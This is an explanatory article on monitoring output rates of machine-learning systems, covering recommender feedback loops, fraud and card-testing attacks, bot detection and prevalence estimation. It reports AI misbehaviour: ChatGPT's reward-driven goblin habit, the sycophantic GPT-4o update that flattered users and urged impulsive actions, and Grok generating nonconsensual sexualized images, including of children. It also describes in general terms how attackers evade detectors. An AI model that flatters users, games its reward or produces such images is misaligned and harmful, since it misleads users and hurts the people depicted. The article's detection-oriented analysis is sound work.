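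In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of choices by 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm users, starting from their real purchases and listening histories. They retrained the recommenders monthly and varied how often people followed the recommendations. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item sells equally and close to 1 if a few items get nearly all sales. For one recommender on the Amazon data, the coefficient ended at 0.71 if nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 if everyone always did. Following the recommendations made much less difference on the Last.fm data.

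Concentration grew more slowly as the simulation went on, which suggests a plateau. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), an earlier simulation of online retail, also found that purchases became concentrated in a few products that were already popular.

In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, each person's consumption became less varied over time at every level of adoption, even in runs where nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. Simulated people who choose for themselves draw 40% of their options from things they have bought often before, which may narrow their choices by itself.

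### Measured shares on a real platform

Most of the evidence for these loops comes from simulations. Barlacchi and colleagues explain that researchers seldom get access to platforms' data and can observe only short periods.

The most informative real case is a randomized experiment on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the app ran a one-week campaign of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. This changed at most about one in 400 of a typical user's daily recommendations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

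The campaign backfired. Late-night use rose by almost 15% that week, and the mix of recommendations shifted in categories unrelated to sleep.

| Category | Share in the comparison group | Relative change, campaign week | Relative change, next 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Automobiles | 2.33% | −1.47% | −1.79% |
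| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

The app stopped promoting the videos after a week, so the later changes need another explanation. Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign revealed a demand for entertainment that the recommender had underestimated, and that the system then learned from the new clicks. The videos might instead have changed people's tastes, as an advertisement can. The researchers consider this less likely, but if they did, the recommender would still have carried the change into later recommendations.

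The share of games rose only from 3.92% to about 4.07% among the users assigned to the campaign. They were a tenth of all users, so a chart for the whole app would hardly have changed. Luo and colleagues could detect the increase only because they had a randomly chosen comparison group. The increase in late-night use had shrunk to 3.6% by the eighth week, so the loop did not keep amplifying itself. If their explanation is right, the shift in recommendations was also partly an improvement, because the app was showing people more of what they wanted to watch.

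Learning from clicks doesn't always concentrate attention. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that, in a test on a news site, personalizing recommendations reduced the share of popular articles in them by more than 4% relative to the existing system. That system already weighted popularity heavily, so personalization weakened an existing feedback loop.

Evidence on random exploration is also mixed. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* reports that exploration enlarged the range of videos its platform could usefully recommend. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that on another video feed, categories new to the user made up only 6.2% of what people saw, and inserting randomly chosen videos from such categories did not significantly increase discovery.

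### ChatGPT's goblins

Language models can enter a similar loop when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case with unusually good measurements.

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

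OpenAI writes that the level "did not look especially alarming" at the time. It was probably judging harm rather than statistical significance. If one answer in 100,000 contained the word "goblin" before the release, the count in ten million answers would have risen from about 100 to 275. That is a difference of more than 17 standard deviations if answers are independent. But the word does little harm in an answer, and 275 in ten million is still very few.

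By March 2026, with GPT-5.4 in use, ChatGPT was mentioning creatures much more often, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it broke the mentions down by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its answers mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities.

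Such a habit can easily go unnoticed in a chart of the total, as can a rise on a single hospital ward. If the word had appeared at ten times its usual rate in Nerdy answers and stayed at its usual rate elsewhere, the overall rate would have risen by just 22.5%.

OpenAI then looked for a cause in training, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. A reward is a score used in training to make high-scoring answers more likely, and this one gave higher scores to answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

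The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, but a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other answers. When OpenAI tracked mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. OpenAI then uses some of the model's answers as examples in later training, which strengthens the habit.

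OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train the next model, GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so a feedback loop was possible. But OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without those examples, so it is unclear how much they added to the habit. The reward alone could have spread it from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones, because the same model writes both.

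OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of creatures dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. Users found it before OpenAI had explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

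An operator can undo a bad software release in hours, but a habit that enters through training can reach the next model before anyone has traced it. A small early rise in such a habit therefore deserves more attention than its immediate harm would justify. Counting how often the habit appears in outputs is a much better way to detect the rise than testing by hand. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of failed attempts to get GPT models to mention goblins in simple chats. If one answer in 1,000 contains a goblin, there is about a 90% chance that 100 test questions will turn up none.

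### The sycophancy update

A year earlier, OpenAI had caught a much more serious change within days. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear by Sunday, April 27. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

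Flattery was much easier to notice than goblins because it appeared all at once and affected ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI missed the model's sycophancy before launch, despite having several signals. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard behavior tests. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they had not been looking for sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting its tests and metrics over the people who had talked to the model.

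The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI judged the new model partly by the same kind of user ratings it had used in training. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained on such ratings should score well on them whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering.

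The share of answers that flatter the user or endorse a dubious claim would have been a more independent measure. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. By August 2025 it was measuring sycophancy in real traffic. According to preliminary figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the prevalence of sycophancy in GPT-5's main model fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

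The same document describes GPT-5's router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers each question. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as users' preferences and their decisions to switch models. This could create another feedback loop, because the router learns from reactions to its own choices. The share of questions sent to each model is an output rate, and it can drift as the router learns.

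### Baselines that grow with the loop

Operators often compare the current rate with a recent average, which adapts to gradual changes in the world but also to those caused by a feedback loop. For example, in a system that retrains every week, a category with 2% of recommendations and a click advantage of only 1.03 grows to 8.7% of recommendations after a year.

Suppose the operator sets an alarm to go off when the share is 20% above its average over the previous four weeks. The alarm never goes off, because the average rises along with the share and the gap between them never reaches 8%. The same rule triggers an alarm in week 7 if the share is compared with a fixed reference of 2%. A longer rolling window would lag further behind and might eventually catch the growth, but it would still miss a slower loop.

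Comparing each model only with its predecessor also misses gradual growth. If three releases in a row each increase the use of a word by 40%, each stays under a 50% limit, but together they raise its use by 174%. OpenAI's first goblin measurement compared GPT-5.1 with the period before its release, but the company concedes that the habit may have begun earlier, in which case the baseline already included some of the growth.

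A fixed reference gets out of date as tastes and topics change, so an operator has to choose its period carefully and replace it deliberately rather than let it move forward automatically. It also can't show why a rate has risen. To investigate the cause, the operator can hold a random group of users out of the feedback loop by giving them recommendations that don't depend on recent clicks. If gaming's share climbs from 2% to 20% in the main system while the held-out users click on gaming videos as often as before, the loop is the likely cause. If the held-out users also click on gaming videos more often, something outside the recommender has probably changed. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* divides the pool of videos as well as the users, because discoveries made for one group can otherwise affect the other's recommendations.

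### Alerts that prevent what they predict

A recommender's outputs create the clicks that seem to confirm them. A medical alert, by contrast, can lead to treatment that prevents the illness, so a good alert appears in the hospital's records as a false one.

In the earlier hospital example, the model flags 650 of 10,000 patients, including 160 of the 200 who would become seriously ill without treatment. Suppose early treatment prevents the illness in half of those 160.

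| | Without treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 650 | 650 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

More effective treatment makes the model look worse. If treatment prevented all 160 illnesses, the records would show 650 false alarms, 40 missed cases and a sensitivity of zero.

A higher false positive rate could also produce a positive predictive value of 12%, but it would have doubled the output rate to 13%. If the output rate is still 6.5%, the hospital should check whether staff have become better at acting on alerts before concluding that the model has failed.

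Retraining on these records turns the bias into a loop. Suppose the hospital raises an alert when the estimated risk is above 8%, and one group of patients has a 10% risk without treatment but 5% if doctors respond to an alert. A model trained on the treated patients estimates their risk at 5% and stops flagging them. Doctors then stop treating them early, their risk in the next batch of records is 10% again, and the alerts return after the next retraining. If the group accounts for 200 of the 650 alerts, the output rate swings between 6.5% and 4.5% even though neither the patients nor the code changes.

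Chaney and colleagues describe a related bias in recommenders. Data collected while one recommender is running tends to favor similar recommenders in later tests, so the existing recommender looks better than it should, whereas an effective medical alert looks worse than it should. They advise platforms to log what the system recommended as well as what users did. A hospital can likewise record each alert and the treatment that followed, and account for both when it evaluates or retrains the model.

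A hospital can also run a model silently, as Mass General Brigham did with the new version of the Epic Sepsis Model, so that alerts can't influence treatment. The labels are still imperfect, because doctors treat many patients early without an alert. Withholding a random sample of live sepsis alerts would give more accurate labels but put patients at risk. A bank has more freedom, since it can let a few small flagged payments through and learn which ones were fraudulent.

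## Attacks and misuse: when the rate rises, falls or stays still

A feedback loop shifts the output rate without anyone intending it, whereas an attacker shifts it by choosing the system's inputs. A skilled attacker also learns which inputs the system does not react to, so clumsy attacks tend to show up on a chart of the rate, but skilled ones may not.

### What an attack does to the rate

Suppose a payment system usually flags a share r of payments. Hostile traffic then arrives and makes up a share a of the new total, and the system flags a share q of it. If the system treats everyone else as before, then

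new rate = (1 − a) × r + a × q

This equals r + a × (q − r). The rate rises if the system flags hostile payments more often than ordinary ones and falls if it flags them less often. If it flags both equally often, the rate doesn't move, however large the attack.

Suppose a system flags 2% of ordinary payments, and an attack makes up 5% of all payments. If the attack is crude and the system flags 60% of it, the overall rate rises to 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%. If the attackers make their payments look ordinary and the system flags only 0.5% of them, the rate falls to about 1.93%. At 100,000 payments a day, the control limits for chance variation are 1.87% and 2.13%, so this drop is too small to distinguish from chance.

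The table shows what happens to the fraud itself, assuming 1% of ordinary payments are fraudulent and the system catches 80% of that fraud. The extra 5% of traffic in the last column consists of decoys, harmless payments that someone has made to look suspicious.

| Per 100,000 payments | Usual day | Crude attack | Skilled attack | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 5,950 | 5,950 | 950 |
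| Correct flags | 800 | 3,760 | 785 | 760 |
| False flags | 1,200 | 1,140 | 1,140 | 4,140 |
| All flags | 2,000 | 4,900 | 1,925 | 4,900 |
| Missed fraud | 200 | 2,190 | 5,165 | 190 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 77% | 41% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 63% | 13% | 80% |

In the skilled attack, missed fraud grows about 26-fold while the number of flags drops by 75. Reviewers would not notice the attack either, because the share of flags that are correct hardly changes. The crude attack can be detected, but about 2,000 of its payments still get through.

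When a system flags few cases, its flag rate is a particularly poor detector of evasion because it cannot fall far. Even if the system missed every hostile payment, the rate would drop only from 2% to 1.9%. A rise is more informative because, unlike a flat rate, it shows the minimum size of the attack. For the rate to reach 4.9%, hostile payments must make up at least 3% of traffic, even if the system flags all of them.

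### Floods of false flags

The crude attack and the decoys produce the same 4.9% flag rate but call for opposite responses. The crude attack raises prevalence, so each flag is more likely than usual to be correct. Decoys raise the false positive rate, and attackers may use them to exhaust the people who check the flags.

Suppose the reviewers can check 2,500 flags a day. On a usual day they check all 2,000 flags and find 800 frauds. On the decoy day they can check only about half of the 4,900 flags, so if they check them in random order, they find about 390 of the 760 frauds the model flagged. The model's sensitivity is still 80%, but the combined sensitivity of the model and reviewers has fallen to 41%.

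The sepsis alert surge of 2020, which no attacker caused, shows how quickly extra flags can overwhelm staff. If an attacker floods a fraud detector with decoys, raising the threshold for everyone would reduce reviewers' workload but miss more real fraud, which may be what the attacker wants. If the decoys resemble one another, reviewers can instead group similar flags and check a few from each group first.

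### Card testing at Stripe

Criminals who buy stolen card numbers find out which cards still work by trying each one on a tiny payment or saving it on a shopping site. This is called card testing. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, tracked a wave of card testing from February to August 2022. At the peak, its fraud prevention system, Radar, blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. Attempts had grown more than a hundredfold since 2019.

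For scale, Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, gives in The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* a later figure of about 50,000 transactions a minute, or 72 million a day.

Stripe tracked the wave by counting attempts across many merchants. A single merchant sees less and may notice only when the damage is serious. The chief executive of AdBlock, a Stripe customer, recalls that the company nearly lost the ability to process payments because of the number of fraudulent transactions. Merchants pay a fee for each attempt, and Stripe warns that card testing can bankrupt a small merchant in a few hours.

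An attack changes the flag rate more at a small shop than at a large one. Sands describes fraudsters hiding a few hundred to a thousand charges of 30 or 50 cents each among a large retailer's hundreds of thousands of charges. Suppose 200 of a retailer's 300,000 charges are tests and the usual flag rate is 2%. Even if the system flagged every test, the rate would reach only 2.07%, just inside the upper control limit of 2.08%. At a shop with 50 orders a day, the same 200 flagged tests would push the rate to about 80%.

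Stripe got better at detecting card testing at large merchants by looking at sequences of payments instead of single ones. One 30-cent charge looks harmless, but 200 nearly identical charges at regular intervals look suspicious. According to Sands, the share of card testing Stripe detected at these merchants rose from 59% to 97%. That is a relative increase of 64%, which matches the figure Stripe had announced.

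If those percentages apply to individual charges, the number of blocked tests would also have risen by 64% even if criminals had not changed what they were doing. Anyone watching only that number could have attributed the rise to a new wave of attacks instead of a better model.

Other defenses can also distort the flag rate. In 2022 Stripe added dozens of rate limiters, which cap the number of requests its systems will process in a short period, and these blocked nearly 40 million tests that year. If a limiter stops requests before the fraud model sees them, the model's flag rate can fall in the middle of an attack. Radar can also tighten its blocking threshold when risk scores rise in part of the traffic, such as payments from one region. The flag rate then rises because of both the attack and the stricter threshold. To separate these effects, an operator needs to count requests before they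 reach the limiters and record every threshold change.

Labels are little help at first, because cardholders' disputes arrive late and card networks do not label card testing at all. The decline rate, the share of payments that the cardholder's bank refuses, is available immediately. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* lists a higher decline rate among the consequences of an attack.

The attack formula also works for declines, with a different q. Suppose banks refuse 5% of a shop's ordinary payments and 80% of the tests. If tests make up 5% of traffic, the decline rate rises from 5% to 8.75%, even if the fraud model flags none of the tests. Attackers can make a test look like an ordinary purchase, but they can't easily avoid declines, because they are testing the cards to find out which ones banks will refuse.

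### The Grok image surge

An image generator has at least two output rates worth watching: the share of requests it refuses and the share of its images that break the rules. If its safeguards are weak, the refusal rate may hardly change during a wave of abuse, because the generator produces the abusive images requested.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, edits photos on request through its public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress or sexualize people in photos without their consent. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31. Interest surged that day, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times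 as many.

Users of X were already complaining about Grok's nonconsensual sexualized images by December 31, before anyone had published a count. That day, the detection company Copyleaks browsed Grok's public photo tab and found roughly one such image a minute (*Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation*, 2025). About a week later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. That is more than 100 a minute, but the two counts used different criteria and methods, so they don't give a reliable growth rate.

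On January 6, X's head of product announced that a surge of traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, and he did not mention the images. Staff may have known more than the company made public, but few people were responsible for checking. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok.

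Estimates of the sexualized share vary with the definition. Conger and colleagues put it at 41% or more, counting only images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images (65%) as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualized images in total.

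The share before the surge is harder to determine. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) found that 53% of 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 showed people in minimal attire. That period includes the first two days of the surge, which could have supplied most of the sample, so the figure doesn't establish that the share was already high and only the volume changed.

If ordinary use continued at its earlier level, about 93% of the images posted during the surge were extra. By the attack formula, between 62% and 70% of those extra images must have been sexualized for the overall share to reach 65%, whatever the share was before the surge.

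For the most serious abuse, the count is much more informative than the rate. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children, only 0.5% of its sample. At that rate, Grok made more than 23,000 such images in the period, with a sampling error of roughly 20% either way.

On January 8, X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users, and the following week it announced a ban on images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up to Bouchaud's report, found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14. But that figure covers only the public account, and Grok's app and website could still produce far more explicit images in private. The public rate could therefore fall even if some of the abuse had just moved to the app and website.

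The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok was still making sexualized images of people after the restrictions, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

### Telling an attack from drift

The Grok surge was obvious from the number of images. Request volume is also worth checking for smaller attacks, because an attack usually adds requests and a fault such as a wrong unit or a misplaced threshold usually doesn't. A flash sale also adds requests, but if the customers are ordinary, it raises the number of flags and not the flag rate.

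Timing can help distinguish an attack from a fault when hostile traffic doesn't follow the daily rhythm of ordinary customers. Suppose the 5,000 crude payments in the table arrive evenly over 24 hours. They raise the flag rate from 2% to 4.1% at midday, when there are 5,500 ordinary payments an hour, and to 12% at 4 a.m., when there are only 1,000. A fault that affects all payments equally would raise the rate by about the same amount at every hour.

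Flags concentrated in a few networks also suggest an attack. If the crude attack comes from 20 networks, those networks supply at least 3,000 of the day's 4,900 flags. A faulty threshold would leave the flags spread across networks much as before. But concentration doesn't prove an attack. The suspicious debits that German banks noticed in August 2025 came through a single company, PayPal, whose filter had reportedly failed.

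Attackers can also spread out their activity. Stripe describes fraudsters who divide stolen-card activity among several accounts to delay detection, and Merchant Risk Council's *Using AI to Combat Rising Card Testing* (2025), a summary of a talk by Sony and Stripe, reports that attacks are becoming more distributed. Misuse by the general public may be spread out from the start. The 20,000 Grok images in Bouchaud's sample came from requests by 8,500 users, so banning a few accounts would probably have achieved little. However, those users include people who asked for harmless images, so a smaller group may have made most of the sexualized requests.

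### Segment rates at Cloudflare

Breaking the rate down by segment can show where a change began. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, handles more than 55 million requests a second and uses a machine learning model to estimate which ones come from bots. Means explains in *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* that Cloudflare's engineers used to track the overall share of requests that the model scored as bots. When that share changed, they had to work out by hand which kinds of traffic were responsible.

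Cloudflare now breaks results down by browser, network and protocol (the set of rules that browsers and websites use to communicate). It also checks the model on traffic it already knows to be human or automated. By the output-rate identity, the output rate is almost exactly the false positive rate in a segment with almost no bots, and it is the sensitivity in a segment with only bots. An operator with one segment of each kind can therefore measure separately two quantities that the overall rate combines.

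Home internet connections are one segment with few bots. After an update to Cloudflare's bot detection, monitoring showed the model doing worse on residential networks and flagging legitimate visitors as bots. The engineers didn't know whether a software release then under way had caused this. Cloudflare releases software to one group of data centers at a time, and the decline was spreading through the groups in the same order. The engineers reversed the change before it reached most data centers.

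The overall bot share might have given little warning. Suppose home connections supply 40% of traffic, and the release raises the false-flag rate for them from 1% to 3% at data centers that handle a tenth of all requests. The overall share would rise by only 0.08 percentage points, while the rate for home connections at the affected data centers would triple. An attack through home connections could also raise the flag rate there, but there would be no reason for it to reach each group of data centers at the same time as the new software.

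Tracking a model's scores on known bots can reveal cases it misses. When Cloudflare first switched on its monitoring, it found that the model scored HTTP/3 traffic poorly. The protocol was new, still rare, and absent from the training data. Cloudflare's rule-based detector was still catching bots that used HTTP/3, which limited the harm and supplied labels. The next version of the model was more than 3.5 times as accurate on HTTP/3 traffic.

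This gap came from drift, but an attacker who discovered it could have used it. Checks on known bots may also miss new kinds of attack. Cloudflare's labels come from its rules, customer feedback and research into attack patterns, so they mostly describe bots already recognized. A model can score perfectly on those while missing a new kind. If it flags the new bots about as often as it flags ordinary visitors, the output rate will not change either.

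## Setting a baseline when prevalence changes

Cloudflare can test its model on traffic it already knows is human or automated. A hospital rarely has a ward where it knows that everyone, or no one, has sepsis, so it has only one overall output rate, from which it can't determine both the prevalence and the false positive rate. When the share of patients with alerts doubles from 6.5% to 13%, the hospital has to assume that something has stayed the same, or measure something else, to work out what rate to expect.

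### Working backwards from the rate

Under label shift, sensitivity and the false positive rate keep their old values, so only prevalence can move the output rate. Solving the output-rate identity for prevalence gives

prevalence = (output rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct surveys that rely on imperfect tests. For the example model, an output rate of 13% gives 0.08 / 0.75, or 10.7%, as before.

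The 10.7% estimate can't confirm that the model is working, because the calculation assumes that prevalence caused the whole rise. If the hospital puts 10.7% back into the identity, the expected rate is exactly 13% and the alarm disappears, even if the real cause is a broken laboratory link. The estimate is useful only if someone compares it with other information. If a prevalence of 10.7% would mean far more cases than the hospital has ever treated in a week, the assumption is probably wrong.

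The rate alone is occasionally enough to rule out label shift, the assumption that only prevalence has changed. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) show in *When Bayes goes bad* that under label shift the rate must lie between the false positive rate (if nobody has the condition) and the sensitivity (if everybody does). A rate of 4% in a large hospital would fall outside this range, which would mean that something other than prevalence had changed.

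### Why low prevalence is hard to estimate

The formula needs an accurate false positive rate, especially when the condition is rare. The next table keeps sensitivity at 80% and varies the hospital's estimate of its model's false positive rate.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated prevalence at an output rate of 6.5% | Estimated prevalence at an output rate of 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.3% | 11.8% |
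| 5% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| 7% | −0.7% | 8.2% |

In a usual week, an error of one percentage point changes the estimate by about two thirds, and an error of two points can make it negative. The same errors matter much less in the week with 13%. Sensitivity also matters less. If it were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate for the usual week would rise only from 2.0% to 2.3%.

Even a fairly large validation study leaves a lot of uncertainty about the usual prevalence. If the hospital measured its 5% false positive rate on 1,000 patients without the condition, sampling error in that rate alone gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 3.8% for the prevalence.

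A well-known antibody survey had this problem in April 2020. Researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 tests were positive. After adjusting for who had taken part, they estimated prevalence at between 2.5% and 4.2%, which implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the official count. Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the raw results in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (2020). The test had given 2 false positives in 401 known-negative samples, a rate of 0.5%, but a true rate of 1.5% was also plausible and would by itself have produced about 50 positives in the survey. Their 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0 to 1.8%.

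A survey in Melbourne later that year had a better measure of false positives. The laboratory had tested 800 blood donations from May 2019, before the pandemic, and found three positives, all of which had to be false. An operator can do the same by running a model on old cases that certainly lack the condition, provided they otherwise resemble current ones. Even with this measure, the analysis can go wrong. Kuh and colleagues found that the Melbourne prevalence estimate fell towards zero as statisticians adjusted for more donor characteristics. They traced much of the fall to weak assumptions in the statistical model, which had also distorted its estimate of the false positive rate.

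When the condition is common, the correction may hardly matter. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to search AI agent add-ons for security flaws. It flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the corrected estimate was 26.5%. The classifier's false positive rate was 5.8%, slightly higher than the hospital model's, but the false flags and missed flaws nearly cancelled out.

Developers also use the formula to correct results from AI systems that grade text. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and the researchers corrected its answers using 164 labelled pairs. It wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of about 3%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their results by repeatedly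 resampling the labels. They also caution that the correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

No correction can help if the output doesn't respond to the condition. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automated quality check on a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers found 23 defects. When the output rate, sensitivity and false positive rate are all at or near zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the software never passed the notes to the check. The share of conversations with such a note would have been a more useful output rate to watch.

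### Several conditions at once

Black-box shift estimation, a method from Lipton and colleagues, extends the same formula to models that choose among more than two classes. The operator first measures how often the model gives each output for each true class, using labelled cases it hasn't trained on. These rates form a confusion matrix. The operator then counts the model's outputs on new, unlabelled cases and solves for the prevalences that would produce those counts.

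Suppose a model sorts patients into bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and neither, with the following confusion matrix.

| Model's output | Truly bacterial | Truly viral | Truly neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Viral | 15% | 70% | 5% |
| Neither | 5% | 10% | 90% |

In a usual month, 2% of patients have bacterial pneumonia and 3% have viral pneumonia, so the model gives the output "bacterial" for 7.0% of patients. This month it gives that output for 8.45%, "viral" for 13.65% and "neither" for 77.9%. If b, v and n are the new prevalences in percent, then

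- 8.45 = 0.80b + 0.20v + 0.05n
- 13.65 = 0.15b + 0.70v + 0.05n
- 77.9 = 0.05b + 0.10v + 0.90n

The solution is b = 2, v = 13 and n = 85. Bacterial pneumonia is no more common than before, and the extra "bacterial" outputs are viral cases that the model misclassified.

The two-class formula, which puts everyone without bacterial pneumonia in one group, would have given a bacterial prevalence of 4%, twice the true figure, because that group now contains more viral cases, which raised its false positive rate. Splitting non-cases into classes that look different can therefore make the label shift assumption hold.

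The method also requires that every class appear in the old labelled data and that the model respond differently to each. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as both datasets grow, but the error bound gets worse when the model can barely tell some classes apart. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, points out that each column of the matrix may come from a few hundred cases or fewer, and that solving the equations can turn small chance errors into large ones. Kimura's version produces a range for each prevalence instead of a single number, and pools information across similar classes.

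### Using the scores

Counting outputs treats a patient who barely passes the threshold the same as one whose score indicates near-certain illness. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses the scores instead. Its method, a form of expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating who is sick and updating the estimated prevalence.

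1. Start with the old prevalence as the estimate.
2. Adjust each patient's score to fit the current estimate.
3. Average the adjusted scores to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For a model with two classes, the adjustment is

adjusted score = a × score / (a × score + b × (1 − score))

Here a is the estimated prevalence divided by the old prevalence, and b is the estimated share of people without the condition divided by the old share.

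For simplicity, suppose the hospital model gives only two scores. Flagged patients get 24.6%, the share of them who are sick in a usual week, and the rest get 0.43%. In the week when the model flags 13% of patients, the first round needs no adjustment because the prevalence estimate is still the old 2%. The average score is 0.13 × 24.6% + 0.87 × 0.43%, or about 3.6%.

In the second round, a is 3.6 / 2, or about 1.8, and b is about 0.98. Flagged patients' scores rise to 37% and the others' to 0.8%, so the average is 5.5%. The following rounds give 7.3%, 8.7% and 9.6%, and the estimate settles at 10.7%. This matches the formula's answer because two distinct scores contain no more information than a flag. With a full range of scores, the two methods can disagree.

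The scores have to be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of patients with a score of 10% were sick in the old data. If a model is overconfident, every round builds on its errors.

### How the methods compare

Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes, then applied it to data with a different mix. When the true share of one class was 10%, their method gave an average estimate of 14.7%, while the confusion matrix method gave 18.1%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, their method was closer on two, and the confusion matrix method was closer on the third. The comparison may have put the confusion matrix method at a disadvantage, because they measured the matrix on the network's training data, where a model usually performs better than on new data.

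Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the score-based method finds the right prevalence if the scores are calibrated and the model responds differently to each class. The method's mean squared error could then be between a half and a tenth of that of black-box shift estimation, which loses information because it sorts cases into a few outputs. In Tasche's (2019) simulations for *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, the confusion matrix method gave the widest intervals of the methods tested, and the score-based approach gave some of the narrowest.

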